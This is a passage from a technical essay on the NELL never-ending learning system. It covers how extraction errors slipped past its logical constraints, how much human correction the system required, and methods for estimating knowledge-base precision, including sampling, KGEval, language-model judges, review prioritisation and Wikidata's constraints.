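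The constraints changed too. The ontology grew from 178 predicates in 2010 to 754 by the 2018 paper, and each new category could serve as a rival to older ones. NELL had also begun to treat most constraints as soft and to delete beliefs when its confidence in them fell. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the constraints, which people kept extending while the system ran.

Mitchell and colleagues tested the first ten versions, up to November 2014, on the web as it was in that month. They tested the last two on the web of November 2015 and November 2016. The first ten scores are therefore easier to compare with each other than with the last two.

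A larger text collection probably matters less for the MAP scores, because NELL's stored collection grew from 500 million to 1.233 billion pages only in 2017, after the last version in the test. NELL could also search the live web throughout, with up to 100,000 Google queries a day, so the amount of text it could reach had been growing anyway.

The influence of human feedback is harder to exclude because people marked wrong beliefs throughout these years, including a large number between rounds 100 and 177. Even the oldest version in the audit had therefore already learned from a corrected knowledge base.

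Nobody ran NELL without its constraints for a comparable time, and this is the most important gap in the evidence. Mitchell and colleagues call the coupling of many learning tasks "the primary reason NELL has succeeded". The ten-round experiments support this for the start of a run, but neither audit tests it over the long term. Without a long unconstrained run for comparison, the decline in the first audit does not show that the constraints were useless. In the ten-round experiment, the pattern learner without coupling averaged 41% precision for categories, while the complete NELL system was still at 90% for the beliefs of its first 22 rounds. This comparison is rough because the predicates and modules differed, but it suggests that NELL would have drifted sooner without constraints and agreement among several modules.

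### The knowledge base in 2017

By July 2017, NELL's knowledge base contained about 117 million facts, of which 3.81 million, or about 3%, had high confidence. Mitchell and colleagues define high confidence by nearly the same test that the Knowledge Integrator used to promote candidates in 2010. The other 97% are mostly candidates that NELL had stored but not accepted, so the 3% is not an accuracy rate.

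Both numbers had grown quickly. When the research contract began in October 2012, there were about 15 million facts in total and 350,000 with high confidence, according to Carnegie Mellon University. The high-confidence share rose slightly, from about 2.3% to 3.3%, but this is weak evidence of how many of those facts were true. The notes Hugging Face provides with the data warn that NELL's scores "are not actually probabilistic", so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance of being right. They also suggest an error rate of perhaps as much as 30%, but give no measurement to support it.

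Accuracy varied widely between predicates. Mitchell and colleagues found that well over 95% of the 1,000 most confident predictions were correct for "river", "body part" and "physiological condition", but well under half were correct for "machine learning author" and for the relation between a country and its capital.

They think one reason for these differences is whether a category has close rivals. Many of the people NELL mislabeled as machine learning authors were computer scientists from other fields, and the ontology had no category for those fields. Adding a category for authors in human–computer interaction, for example, would give NELL relevant negative examples for machine learning authors. This agrees with McIntosh's experiments on the choice of rival categories.

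Another reason is that some categories are small. There are very few planets, so a program that keeps looking for more will propose things like "asteroid ida". In a few categories, such as sports positions, one early error had spread to many other phrases.

NELL could not detect which of its categories were going wrong. Mitchell and colleagues write that it had learned no useful new member of "country" for a year and did not detect this, so it kept searching. A person reading the list would have seen the problem quickly. This is a serious weakness in a system that depends on its constraints for oversight, because "river" and "machine learning author" went through the same checks and only human judges could detect the difference in quality.

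### The end of the run

Mitchell's *Never Ending Language Learning* dates the start of NELL's run to 12 January 2010. The end date is less certain. The belief set that Hugging Face distributes comes from round 1,115 and has about 2.77 million entries, a million fewer than the high-confidence beliefs counted in July 2017. NELL may have deleted some beliefs, or the two sources may count them differently.

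NELL slowed from about one round a day in early 2010 to about one every six days between July 2017 and March 2018. At that pace, it would have reached round 1,115 around the middle of 2018. The latest threads on Google Groups' *NELL*, a forum for people who used the data, are from February and March 2019 and report that the project's web server was unavailable. The run had probably ended by about that time, although the server failure does not prove that the learning had stopped. The last version in the second audit came from round 1,026, so neither audit covers the final 90 or so rounds.

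## How errors got past NELL's constraints

The audits counted NELL's errors but explained few of them. The most detailed record of individual errors is an appendix to Carlson's 2010 thesis, which describes what went wrong in 22 categories and five relations during the first 66 rounds. The appendix shows how errors passed the checks, but not how common each kind was, because Carlson chose which categories and relations to include. Mitchell and colleagues add cases from later years. More constraints could have stopped some of the errors. Stopping others would have required better inference from the constraints NELL already had, or information from outside the system.

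### One ambiguous word, two modules

NELL's mistakes about baked goods began with a correct belief, that cookies are baked goods. This belief led the pattern learner to adopt "X are enabled in", a phrase from sentences about web browsers, as a pattern for the category. The pattern matched "persistent cookies", which are small files that websites store on a visitor's computer. The spelling classifier also labeled the phrase a baked good, because it had learned that phrases ending in "cookies" usually are. Carlson and colleagues report that the Knowledge Integrator promoted "persistent cookies" to a belief because two modules supported it.

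If that was the only pattern supporting the phrase, the pattern learner's confidence was just 0.5. The spelling classifier's confidence had to be at least 0.75. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong at most one time in eight. But both had learned from the same ambiguous word, so almost any phrase about browser cookies could cause both to make the same mistake.

The category then spread to phrases that don't contain "cookie". In round 23, according to Carlson, NELL promoted "tracking cookies", "cookie information" and "encryption technology", and many other technology terms followed. Each new member supported the patterns it occurred with. For example, once "internet cookies" counts as a baked good, a pattern like "deleted my X" looks like evidence that X is a baked good, and "files" fits that pattern too. *NELL: The Computer that Learns* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2010)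 describes a "domino effect" of mistakes in the category.

Some errors did not spread. In round 58, the list extractor proposed actors' names with fragments of web-page code attached, such as "{ options option value } sarah chalke". NELL promoted many of them, but the category did not drift afterwards. Such strings almost never appear in ordinary sentences, which may be why the pattern learner learned no harmful patterns from them.

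A general category for software or computing could have limited the errors in the baked goods category. The 2010 ontology had none, so NELL had no competing category for "encryption technology". With one, "X are enabled in" could have become a negative pattern for baked goods. Better inference alone would not have helped, because the false beliefs did not conflict with any others.

Carlson and colleagues proposed that NELL ask a person about doubtful patterns. For example, the pattern "X are enabled in" is likely to occur with only a few baked goods, which suggests that either the pattern is bad or NELL has not yet found part of the category. A person can tell which within seconds, and one answer applies to every phrase the pattern would add.

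### Word forms that confirmed themselves

Carlson's notes attribute errors in 14 of the 22 categories to the spelling classifier. If the classifier learns too general a cue, such as a word ending, the new members that cue brings in all contain it, so the next round of training makes the cue look more reliable.

| Category | Cue | Phrases wrongly promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Beverage | Contains "coffee" | "coffee this morning", "metal coffee" |
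| Board game | Contains "life" | "life catering", "life band" |
| Condiment | Begins with "sauce" | "sauce engine", "sauce world" |
| Fruit | Ends in "recipes" | "avocado recipes", "apples recipes" |
| Movie | Begins with "contact" | "contact customer support", "contact the director" |
| Mountain range | Ends in "mountains" | "what plants grow in the mountains" |

Some of these cues probably came from correct members, since Life is a board game and *Contact* is a film. The cue for fruit came from an error. NELL promoted "nut recipes" and "fruit recipes" in round 6, the classifier learned the ending from them, and many more recipes followed.

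The classifier was the only support for just 423 of the 242,453 beliefs in the first audit. But the counts that Carlson and colleagues give imply that it supported at least about 80,000 others together with another module, a third of the total. Its main effect was therefore to provide the second source of support that a weak candidate needed.

The problem persisted in later versions. Mitchell and colleagues found that NELL correctly listed "quarterback" and "first base" as sports positions, but had also become highly confident that phrases ending in "layer" were positions, including "defence layer" and "cloud layer". The cue may have come from "player", which ends in the same letters. A few such phrases do name positions, and NELL could not easily distinguish them from the rest.

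More exclusion rules would do little about "coffee this morning", because it belongs to no category. They could help with "cloud layer", since the ontology had a category for weather phenomena, but only if NELL first accepted the phrase into that category. Joint inference also needs some evidence against the mistaken belief.

Many of the bad strings are not proper names, so a better method for detecting noun phrases would have removed them before NELL applied any constraints. NELL could not learn a better method because its detection procedure was fixed, which Mitchell and colleagues list among its limitations. Dictionaries or human labels could also have helped, and Carlson thought a few labels might be enough to correct errors that follow such regular patterns.

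### Missing neighbours

NELL accepted airports as cities and catalogs as magazines, which Carlson mentions as typical errors. The 2010 ontology had no categories for airports, catalogs or languages, and NELL classified "Klingon Language" as an ethnic group. In round 10, it classified the score "3-2" as a trophy or tournament, and later did the same with "7-1" and "6-5".

NELL's category for card games shows how a missing neighbouring category can lead to worse errors. Before the category filled with advertising spam, NELL had added "american roulette" and "slot machines", which are casino games but not card games. A category for other casino games might have stopped those early additions, but it would have been less useful later, when the candidates were strings like "free game play slot".

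The category "machine learning author", in which NELL included other computer scientists such as Robert Kraut, had the same weakness. The 2010 ontology included "scientist", but that category can't provide negative examples because people who write about machine learning are often scientists. Mitchell and colleagues propose a narrower category, authors in human–computer interaction, but even that would be only "usually mutually exclusive" with "machine learning author". Some people publish in both fields, so a soft rule would suit this case better than a hard one, which would wrongly reject them.

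A rival category also needs the right members to prevent errors. NELL put many male actors in the category "female" even though the ontology contained "male". Carlson explains that the seeds for "male" should have included actors. The constraint between the two categories could help only once "male" contained some actors.

Adding constraints is the right remedy for all these cases, but someone must first anticipate the missing category or notice the errors. NELL's tool for extending its ontology did not supply missing categories, because it proposed only new relations between existing ones. Mitchell and colleagues suggested inventing categories automatically and importing outside ontologies such as DBpedia, which is built from Wikipedia. An imported ontology would add many neighbouring categories at once, including neighbours of categories where nobody had yet noticed a problem.

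### Small categories that kept growing

None of the constraints limited the size of a category, so NELL could keep proposing new planets, such as "counter earth". The Knowledge Integrator limited how many candidates it promoted in each round, but not the total.

In the category "country", false candidates outnumbered true ones. Each category that Jiang and colleagues studied had roughly 5,000 to 10,000 candidate members in round 165, but there are only about 200 countries. Misspellings and alternative names account for some of the excess. *Large-Scale Knowledge Graph Identification using PSL* (Pujara, Miao and colleagues, 2013) lists six versions of Kyrgyzstan in NELL's data, including "kyrgistan" and "kyrgyz republic". But even if every country had six versions, more than three quarters of 5,000 candidates would be false.

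NELL's F1 score for countries was 0.33, the lowest of the 23 predicates that Jiang and colleagues tested. Joint inference raised it to 0.38 without human labels and to 0.50 with labels for other predicates, still far below the scores above 0.95 for cities and athletes. Many errors remained, possibly because few other categories are candidates for a phrase that merely resembles a country name.

A rule that there are at most eight planets would immediately show that a longer list contained errors, but not which entries were wrong. If the system kept its earliest beliefs, the rule could preserve false planets and exclude real ones. Such a rule also requires knowing how many members a category has, which people know for planets but not for emotions or athletes.

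Mitchell and colleagues wanted NELL to detect when a category was full and move its effort elsewhere. For the smallest categories, an outside list would be simpler. Someone who can look up the number of planets can usually look up their names too, in which case the system doesn't need to learn the category.

### Type checks on unreliable types

Type checks rely on NELL's own categories, so errors in a category weaken them. In its first run, NELL recorded the pair (Dublin Airport, Ireland) as a city and its country. The type check should have rejected the airport, but it only required "Dublin Airport" to be a candidate for the city category.

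Some types were too broad from the start. NELL's constraints allowed "PC" as Microsoft Office's product type because "PC" counted as an "item", a category that also included clothing, furniture, plants, mushrooms and body parts. Carlson and colleagues proposed a narrower category, which could have excluded "PC".

The relation between states and countries had a similar gap. NELL promoted ("Air Force", "U.S.") and ("DOE", "U.S."), treating the Air Force and the Department of Energy as U.S. states. Carlson suggested adding a category for government organisations, which could have allowed the check to reject these pairs.

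Joint inference can also use uncertain categories. Jiang and colleagues describe two candidate facts that had equal confidence: that Adobe makes "Acrobat reader software" and that it makes "Acrobat reader version". There was more evidence that the first phrase was a product, so joint inference favored the first fact. NELL's own checks did not use the strength of this evidence to choose between the two. Without human labels, however, joint inference raised the F1 score for this relation only from 0.56 to 0.58, and it can't make a vague category precise.

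### Right types, wrong relation

A false fact can pass even a strict type check. For the relation between a state and its capital, NELL promoted many pairs in which the city is in the state but isn't its capital, such as (Dallas, Texas). Dallas is a city and Texas is a state, so the types are correct, and the pair also satisfies the rule that a capital lies in its state. The relation had therefore widened from "capital of" to "city in" without breaking any of these constraints.

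Mutual exclusion can't separate these two relations, because every capital is also a city in its state. Carlson identified the main problem as a lack of near misses, since the ontology contained no relation that could supply (Dallas, Texas) as a negative example. The newspaper relation had a similar problem. NELL concluded from patterns such as "Y Times and X" that many newspapers were based in New York. Each pair was a newspaper and a city, but the pattern did not express where the newspaper was based.

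A rule that each state has only one capital would have caught the drift in the first relation, because (Austin, Texas) and (Dallas, Texas) cannot both be true. Jiang and colleagues say the equivalent rule for countries would be easy to add to their system. Their experiments did not include it, and better inference did not make up for its absence. Without human labels, joint inference lowered the F1 score for national capitals from 0.87 to 0.80.

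The rule would also have exposed this relation's low accuracy for countries in later versions. There are about 200 countries, so if each has one capital, most of NELL's 1,000 most confident pairs had to be wrong, unless many repeated the same fact with different spellings.

The 2010 version of NELL treated every string as a separate thing, so "Saint Paul" and "St. Paul" would have counted as two capitals of Minnesota. A filter that strictly allowed one capital per state would have rejected one correct name because of the other. Later versions learned which names refer to the same thing by comparing the names and the facts NELL held about them. A one-capital rule depends on this matching being accurate.

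Learned rules could produce many errors of the same kind. In round 40, NELL adopted a rule that every football team plays in the NFL, the American professional league. It then listed "Aggies", a college team, and "Brazil", whose national team plays soccer, as NFL teams. The rule had also passed the human check on learned rules.

Part of the problem is that "football" names two sports. Later versions of NELL could place a word in several categories, but that does not help when both meanings are sports. NELL would have needed outside information about the two sports, or enough counterexamples from other leagues to lower the rule's estimated probability.

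### Early beliefs that blocked later ones

When NELL accepted "Los Angeles county" as a city, the mistake blocked the correct label. It could also affect how NELL labeled other phrases, because a county on the city list counts against the patterns that correctly identify counties.

More constraints can make this problem worse, because each added exclusion rule lets an early false belief block another correct label. A designer who adds categories in response to drift therefore also makes the first mistakes more harmful, unless the system can reconsider them.

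The remedy is better inference, such as the joint inference that resolved the Los Angeles case. Carlson also contrasts NELL's method with constraint-driven learning, an earlier technique that relabels its examples in every round instead of labeling them only once.

Later versions of NELL could delete a false belief when its support weakened, but modules that had trained on the mistake might go on supporting it. For "persistent cookies", the evidence from the pattern and from the spelling could grow stronger as similar phrases joined the category. NELL would then delete the belief only if someone or something outside the loop provided contrary evidence.

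### Constraints that reached only direct neighbours

Even when NELL had enough information to correct a mistake, the correction could take several rounds. Its modules had proposed that Kyrgyzstan was both a country and a bird. They had also found, with high confidence, that the Kyrgyz Republic has a capital, Bishkek. Pujara and colleagues use this case to show how facts about one name can correct another:

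1. Only countries have capitals in this relation, so the Kyrgyz Republic is a country.
2. The Kyrgyz Republic and Kyrgyzstan are the same place, so Kyrgyzstan is a country.
3. No country is a bird, so Kyrgyzstan is not a bird.

NELL's Knowledge Integrator did not follow such chains within one round, because it re-examined only directly linked beliefs. For example, it checked the types of a new relation fact but did not use that fact to revise the types in the same round, so a chain of three steps could take three rounds. Near the end of the run, when a round lasted about six days, the modules could train on the mistake for more than two weeks.

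Pujara and colleagues solved for all the facts together. Their system gives every fact a truth value between 0 and 1. A rule of the form "if A and B, then C" requires that

C ≥ max(0, A + B − 1).

If "the Kyrgyz Republic is a country" has a value of 0.95, and the names "Kyrgyz Republic" and "Kyrgyzstan" have a similarity of 0.9, then "Kyrgyzstan is a country" must have a value of at least 0.95 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.85. The exclusion rule then limits "Kyrgyzstan is a bird" to at most 1 − 0.85 = 0.15. The system looks for the set of values that best fits the extracted evidence while satisfying all the constraints.

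This method scaled to NELL's data from round 194, in January 2011, processing more than a million candidate facts and about 80,000 declared constraints in 12 hours. Mitchell and colleagues considered it more effective than NELL's own procedure and hoped to adopt it.

The second step in the Kyrgyzstan example needed information that the constraints did not contain. Pujara and colleagues measured how similar two names were by matching them to Wikipedia articles, with help from YAGO, a separate database of facts and alternative names. The method therefore combined better inference with outside information, and its results can't show how much the better inference would have achieved alone.

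Precision was 96% among the 1% of facts with the highest truth values, 90% among the top 10%, and 74% among the top quarter. So about one in four facts in the top quarter was wrong, even with outside help and a solution that satisfied every declared constraint.

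## How much human correction was needed

NELL's constraints missed so many errors that people had to look for them by hand. Its designers had planned to give it 10 to 15 minutes of human help a day. In the first 67 days they gave less than that, because they only approved or rejected the rules NELL had learned. They began correcting beliefs in June 2010, at about round 100, when about a quarter of the predicates had gone badly wrong.

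### The first reviews

Mitchell and colleagues described the new routine in a talk in October 2010. Every ten rounds, someone spent about five minutes reviewing each predicate. At the first review, 137 of NELL's 182 predicates needed little or no correction, with an estimated precision of at least 90%. The other 45 needed major correction.

The reviewer could mark individual beliefs as wrong, which gave NELL negative examples. If a predicate had drifted, the reviewer could also pick the round when it became unreliable and delete everything NELL had added to it since.

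The category "emotion" shows why a few minutes could be enough. By round 100 it had 2,636 members. The earliest included "shame", "guilt" and "regret", and the latest included "policy relevance", "split personality" and "practical assistance". The patterns had changed in the same way, from "feelings such as X" to "browser with JavaScript X". A person can see the drift by comparing the two ends of the list, without judging the entries in between.

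In the first review, a collaborator marked 6,009 beliefs as wrong and deleted another 76,602 because their predicates had drifted. Together, these made up 24% of the 345,024 beliefs NELL had accepted by then. A few dozen decisions about where a predicate went wrong removed almost 13 times as many beliefs as thousands of individual labels did. But the method is crude because it also deletes correct beliefs, such as "mild bitterness", which was among the latest emotions.

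Mitchell and colleagues put the precision of the knowledge base at 71% before the reviews and 87% after they began. Deletion alone could explain this rise. If 71% of the 345,024 beliefs were correct, about 100,000 were wrong. Removing 82,611 wrong beliefs would have raised precision to 93%, so precision could have reached 87% even if the reviewer had also deleted many correct beliefs. The rise is weak evidence that NELL had become better at learning, though it is good evidence that people could clean the knowledge base.

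### Minutes or hours

Reviewing 182 predicates at five minutes each takes about 15 hours. By October 2010 NELL had 490 predicates, which would take about 41 hours. Ten rounds took roughly three weeks at that stage, so a full review every ten rounds would have required nearly two hours of work a day, about eight to twelve times the planned amount.

*NELL: The Computer that Learns*, the university's account from that autumn, says that the team "spends a few minutes scanning for errors" every two weeks, which suggests far less work. Both accounts could be right if the university meant a few minutes per predicate, or if the team skipped predicates that were doing well. Neither gives the hours people actually worked, so the 41 hours are only a calculation from the stated routine.

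Most of the time in a full review goes to finding the problems. At five minutes each, the 137 predicates that needed little or no correction would have taken more than 11 of the 15 hours. The reviewer could not safely skip them, because NELL could not reliably detect which of its predicates were failing.

Correction work also grew with the ontology. In October, Mitchell and colleagues estimated that 65% to 75% of predicates were doing well and said the rest were receiving significant correction. The rest would be about 120 to 170 of the 490 predicates, compared with 45 at the first review. Many predicates were new, so this doesn't mean the old ones had become worse. The errors in the first run were a reason to add categories that provide better negative examples, but more categories also give people more to check.

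### Approving rules and relations

People approved 92% of the rules NELL proposed in its first 66 rounds. The rule learner ran six times in that period and produced an average of 66.5 new rules each time. By round 120, according to Mitchell and colleagues, NELL had learned 565 rules, and people had approved 486 of them (86%). If both counts come from the same run of NELL, people approved only about 72% of the later rules. NELL may have found the safest rules first, or its beliefs may have become a worse source of rules.

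The table shows three of the rules that people rejected. NELL estimated each rule's probability from the cases in its knowledge base that supported or contradicted it. Open cases are those where the rule applied but NELL did not yet have an answer.

| Rejected rule | Estimated probability | Supporting cases | Contradicting cases | Open cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A team that plays basketball plays in the NBA | 0.94 | 35 | 0 | 35 |
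| If a city is in a state that shares its name with an NBA team, it is the state's capital | 0.80 | 16 | 2 | 23 |
| Every university plays basketball as a team | 0.61 | 246 | 124 | 3,063 |

The first rule had no counterexamples because NELL had recorded no basketball team in another league. A person can see the error immediately, but only with knowledge that NELL lacked. The third rule could have added 3,063 beliefs, compared with the 3,948 that NELL inferred from all 486 approved rules. Checking one rule can therefore save a reviewer from checking thousands of individual beliefs.

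Human review was not always reliable, though. It let through the rule that every football team plays in the NFL, which makes the same mistake as the rejected rule about basketball.

It would also have been hard to keep approving rules by hand. Mitchell and colleagues reported in 2018 that NELL eventually learned hundreds of thousands of them. At ten seconds each, checking 200,000 rules would take more than 550 hours.

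A person also had to approve new relations. NELL proposed them by grouping the phrases that often connect members of two categories, such as drugs and diseases. A trained classifier filtered these proposals before the person made the final choice. NELL gained 62 relations this way, including which foods an animal eats and which drinks go with which foods.

A later program, VerbKB, grouped verbs with similar meanings and proposed 86,000 relations. This was too many for NELL's hardware and software, so the team considered asking its Twitter followers which ones would be most interesting to learn. This would have shortened the list, but interest is a poor test of whether a relation has a clear meaning or enough closely competing relations to keep it from drifting.

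### The feedback log

Mitchell and colleagues counted 85,088 items of negative feedback over NELL's first 802 rounds, an average of 1,467 a month, or 2.4 per predicate per month. A large burst came between rounds 100 and 177, when the regular reviews began. Project members supplied most of the feedback in the first two years. Later, most of it came from visitors to NELL's website and from its Twitter followers.

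The average rate is low enough to fit the original plan. If the first review took the 15 hours that the routine implies, the reviewer marked an error about every nine seconds. At that speed, 1,467 labels a month would take less than four hours, compared with the planned five to seven and a half. The estimate is rough, and volunteers browsing a website probably spend longer on each error.

The log also leaves out some of the human work. Mitchell and colleagues chart the feedback in 78-round intervals, on a scale that ends at 30,000. The 76,602 bulk deletions from the first review would not fit on that scale, so the log apparently doesn't count each one as an item of feedback. People may therefore have removed almost twice as many beliefs as the log suggests, even without counting bulk deletions in later reviews.

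Before the first round, Carlson and colleagues also gave each of 178 predicates 10 to 15 seed examples. They gave each category five starting patterns and each relation five negative examples, usually made by rearranging the correct pairs. That is about 2,700 to 3,600 items, in addition to the ontology and its constraints.

NELL's errors still greatly outnumbered the labels people gave it. The first audit implies that NELL accepted about 64,000 wrong beliefs in 67 days, or about 29,000 a month. That is 20 times the average number of labels logged per month. The two figures cover different periods, but they suggest that people could not have kept the knowledge base accurate by correcting one belief at a time. Each correction had to address other errors too, either by changing what NELL learned next or by leading someone to delete a whole group of beliefs.

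### Supply and need

The log records how much correction people supplied, but nobody ran the same system with different amounts of feedback, so we don't know how much NELL needed. The 1,467 labels a month could have been far more than necessary, or so few that NELL performed much worse than it could have.

The supply of human corrections seems to have depended on how much time people had. In a July 2011 forum thread titled *Regarding the twitter interface*, Bryan Kisiel, one of NELL's developers, wrote that NELL's biggest limitation was a shortage of staff time, because the team had more good ideas than it could pursue. Kisiel added that the team saw so many ways to improve NELL that it was not inclined to worry much about NELL's current mistakes.

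Mitchell and colleagues note that human input fell over time while NELL's reading accuracy rose. We can't tell from these two trends alone how much correction was enough. NELL may have needed less help as it improved, but public interest may also have faded, and old corrections could have kept helping because they served as training examples.

The log also can't be used to determine where correction was most needed. Website visitors mark the errors they happen to see, and they are more likely to notice an odd belief about a celebrity than a false one about a protein. A predicate with no negative feedback may be accurate, or nobody may have looked at it. For the same reason, the proportion of beliefs that received negative feedback is not an estimate of the error rate.

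The team could have measured the need for human correction more directly by starting several copies of NELL from round 100 and giving them different numbers of labels a month, for example 0, 500, 1,500 and 5,000. This was possible because NELL's state depended entirely on its knowledge base. After a year, comparing the precision of each copy's newest beliefs would have shown how much the extra labels helped. The experiment would have required several times the computing power, and people would have had to judge a separate sample from each copy.

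Comparing NELL's first 66 rounds with its later years can't replace such an experiment. Nobody corrected beliefs in those first rounds, but too much else changed afterward, including the measure of accuracy.

### The cost of knowing the error rate

People can adjust the amount of correction sensibly only if they know how accurate the system is. To estimate a precision p to within d either way, with 95% confidence, the number of randomly chosen beliefs that someone must judge is about

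n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d².

If precision is about 90%, estimating it with a margin of 5 percentage points takes 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 138, labels. The required sample is largest at 50% precision, where the same margin takes 384 labels.

For a large knowledge base, the sample size needed to estimate precision hardly depends on the number of beliefs. One sample of 138 would be enough to estimate the overall precision of NELL's 3.81 million high-confidence beliefs, if that precision was about 90%. A person could judge the sample in a morning. But one predicate among hundreds, such as "card game", can fail without noticeably changing the overall figure.

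A separate estimate for each of 750 predicates, about as many as NELL had in the end, would require 138 × 750 = 103,500 labels. That is more than all the negative feedback in NELL's first 802 rounds. At ten seconds a label, the labeling would take about 290 hours, and careful judging would take longer.

Detecting drift takes more labels than making a single estimate because it requires at least two. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85% requires about 680 labels in each of two samples. For a fall from 90% to 80%, the same chance requires about 200 in each. The audits of NELL used 25 labels per predicate in each period in 2010, and about 350 per predicate spread over 12 versions in the later test. They could reveal a collapse in one predicate, but a slow decline could easily have gone unnoticed.

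The later test needed about 11,000 labels for only 31 predicates, which is more than seven months of feedback at the average rate. The same design would need about 266,000 labels for 750 predicates, so measuring NELL's accuracy in this much detail would have taken more human labels than people provided to correct it.

### Using constraints to spread human judgments

Constraints can reduce this work by letting one human judgment settle several beliefs. *KGEval* (Ojha and Talukdar, 2016) does this for knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts, such as NELL's. For example, if a person confirms that Joe Louis Arena is the home stadium of the Red Wings, the type check implies that the arena is a stadium and the Red Wings are a sports team. If a person rejects the belief that the Taj Mahal is a state, the claim that Detroit is in the state of Taj Mahal must also be false.

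In their example with eight beliefs, six are correct, so the true precision is 75%. Judging three well-chosen beliefs is enough to determine whether each of the eight is correct, which gives exactly 75%. Judging three randomly chosen beliefs gave an average estimate of 66.7% over five trials.

The method repeats three steps:

1. It finds the belief whose judgment would settle the largest number of others.
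2. A person judges that belief.
3. The program uses the constraints to work out which other beliefs are now probably correct or incorrect, and updates its estimate of precision.

Ojha and Talukdar's procedure stops when the last ten estimates vary very little, or when no beliefs remain. Finding the best set of beliefs to judge is NP-hard, so they choose one belief at a time. They prove that each new judgment settles fewer additional beliefs as the set grows. A known theorem then guarantees that their procedure settles at least 63% as many beliefs as the best set of the same size.

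Ojha and Talukdar tested their method on 1,860 of NELL's beliefs about sports, which involved 18 predicates and 130 constraints. Human judges had found 91.3% of these beliefs correct. A second test used 1,386 beliefs from YAGO2, another knowledge graph, of which 99.2% were correct. They report that their method estimated accuracy better than competing methods and needed significantly fewer human judgments.

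The savings matter most for individual predicates. An ordinary random sample of about 120 beliefs would estimate the overall precision of the sports beliefs to within 5 points. But the 18 predicates have only about 100 beliefs each, and estimating each predicate's precision to the same margin would take about 1,000 labels, more than half of the set.

The method's weakness is that it assumes the constraints are true, including rules that a program learned from the same knowledge graph. If a person correctly confirms that the Aggies play football, NELL's false rule about football teams could lead the method to count "the Aggies play in the NFL" as correct too, making the estimate too high.

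Constraints also don't help with errors that satisfy all of them. Confirming that Dallas is a city and Texas is a state doesn't settle whether Dallas is the capital of Texas, so a person has to judge that pair directly. The method therefore saves more human work on beliefs that the constraints connect well than on drift that they miss.

Random sampling avoids this problem because it does not rely on the constraints. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026) applied sampling methods for knowledge graphs to entity linking, the task of matching a name in a text to an entry in a reference list. It treats each match as a fact, has an expert judge a sample, and estimates the accuracy of the whole set. The estimates are unbiased (right on average) and come with valid confidence intervals. Ojha and Talukdar's method selects beliefs by how much they imply instead of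 at random, which reduces the number of labels needed but gives up this guarantee.

### Language models as judges

Ojha and Talukdar argue that judging beliefs can't be completely automated, because if a program could do it accurately, developers might as well use that program to build the knowledge graph. Developers now often use language models for both tasks, so it matters how closely the models' judgments match people's.

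*AutoPKG* (2026) describes a system that builds knowledge graphs of product attributes for online shops. People and a language model independently labeled a random sample of 1,000 cases, and they agreed on 86.7% of labels in one task and 84.1% in another. Using the model to label the rest saved about 2,560 hours of human work.

Such a judge may be good enough to compare two systems but still give a misleading error rate. Suppose it is wrong about 13% of true facts and 13% of false ones. If the true precision is 90%, it will accept 0.9 × 0.87 + 0.1 × 0.13 of the facts, or about 80%. If precision then falls to 80%, it will accept about 72%, so the fall will look smaller than it is.

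People can correct for this by using a human-labeled sample to measure how often the judge is wrong on true facts and on false ones. They need to repeat the measurement as the system learns, because the judge may be more likely to accept the system's new errors. This risk is greatest when the judge and the system that extracted the facts are similar language models, since they may make the same mistakes. Human labels are still necessary, but mainly for checking the judge.

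### Choosing what to review

When people can review only part of a knowledge graph, they have to decide what to check. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?*, simulated this choice for facts that language models had extracted from documents. Even with the best of five extraction setups, only 53% of the extracted facts that the researchers could check were correct. In the simulation, a reviewer could check a whole fact or an entity, such as a person or company that appears in many facts. Correcting an entity fixed it in every fact that used it.

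In tests on two graphs, adding entity reviews left more errors than reviewing only individual facts when the entity reviews started with the entities that were most likely to be wrong and appeared in the most facts. With 20% of the effort needed to review every fact, this approach left an extra 3.1% of the original errors in one graph and 4.0% in the other.

The entity most likely to be wrong is not always the best one to correct, because a fact can be wrong in more than one way. Suppose there is a 60% chance that one fact has both the wrong entity and the wrong relation, and a 40% chance that another has only the wrong entity. The first entity is more likely to be wrong, but correcting it alone never makes its fact true, because the relation is still wrong. Correcting the second entity has a 40% chance of repairing its fact.

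Under a better plan, an entity review counts as useful only when the rest of the fact is likely to be correct. On documents Lin and colleagues set aside for testing, this plan removed an extra 1.2% to 1.8% of the original errors compared with one that reviewed only individual facts. The gain is small, and the simulation assumes that reviewers always make the right correction.

Lin and colleagues also show when a better ranking of facts can help. If a reviewer has time for 100 facts and there are at least 100 errors, a perfect ranking would show them 100 errors, so a ranking that already finds 90 can improve by at most ten. In NELL's card game category, all 25 beliefs sampled from the last period of the first audit were wrong, so a better order would hardly have helped, but bulk deletion would have saved much work. In an accurate category such as "river", a reviewer who picks beliefs at random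 will mostly see correct ones, so a good ranking could help them find many more errors per hour.

All these comparisons assume far more human effort than NELL received. Reviewing 20% of its high-confidence beliefs in 2017 would have meant checking about 760,000, nine times the number of corrections logged in its first 802 rounds.

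## Long-lived knowledge bases with constraint checks

Like NELL, Wikidata and YAGO have grown for years under logical constraints. Wikidata is a free knowledge graph that volunteers have edited since 2012, and YAGO is a knowledge base that researchers first released in 2007. Both have rules much like NELL's type checks and exclusions, but neither learns from its own output. People and bots add facts to Wikidata, while YAGO's team extracts them from Wikipedia and, in newer versions, from Wikidata. A false fact can therefore stay in either collection for years without training any software to produce more like it. The two collections show how well constraints find errors when self-training does not multiply them, and how much outside repair the errors still need.

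### How Wikidata declares and reports a constraint

Wikidata calls its relations properties, and editors write the constraints on a property as statements about it. *Formalizing Property Constraints in Wikidata* (Ferranti, Polleres and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "FIFA player ID", which links a person to football's official records. The property's constraint specifies the kind of rule (the item must have another statement), the property required (occupation) and the values allowed (footballer, futsal player, beach soccer player or football manager). Neymar's entry satisfied the rule in March 2022, but the entry for another player, Thiago Neves, broke it because someone had entered a football club as his occupation. Editors could correct the occupation or list him as an exception.

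Ferranti, De Souza and colleagues, in *Formalizing and Validating Wikidata's Property Constraints using SHACL and SPARQL*, count 32 kinds of constraint and estimate that 99% of Wikidata properties have at least one.

Wikidata's software does not enforce any of its constraints. According to a developers' task page on Wikimedia Phabricator, it saves a value that breaks a constraint and shows the editor a warning. Constraints have three levels (mandatory, normal and suggestion), but even a mandatory constraint is only a stronger hint. Wikidata also publishes lists of violations for each property, which people and bots can work through later.

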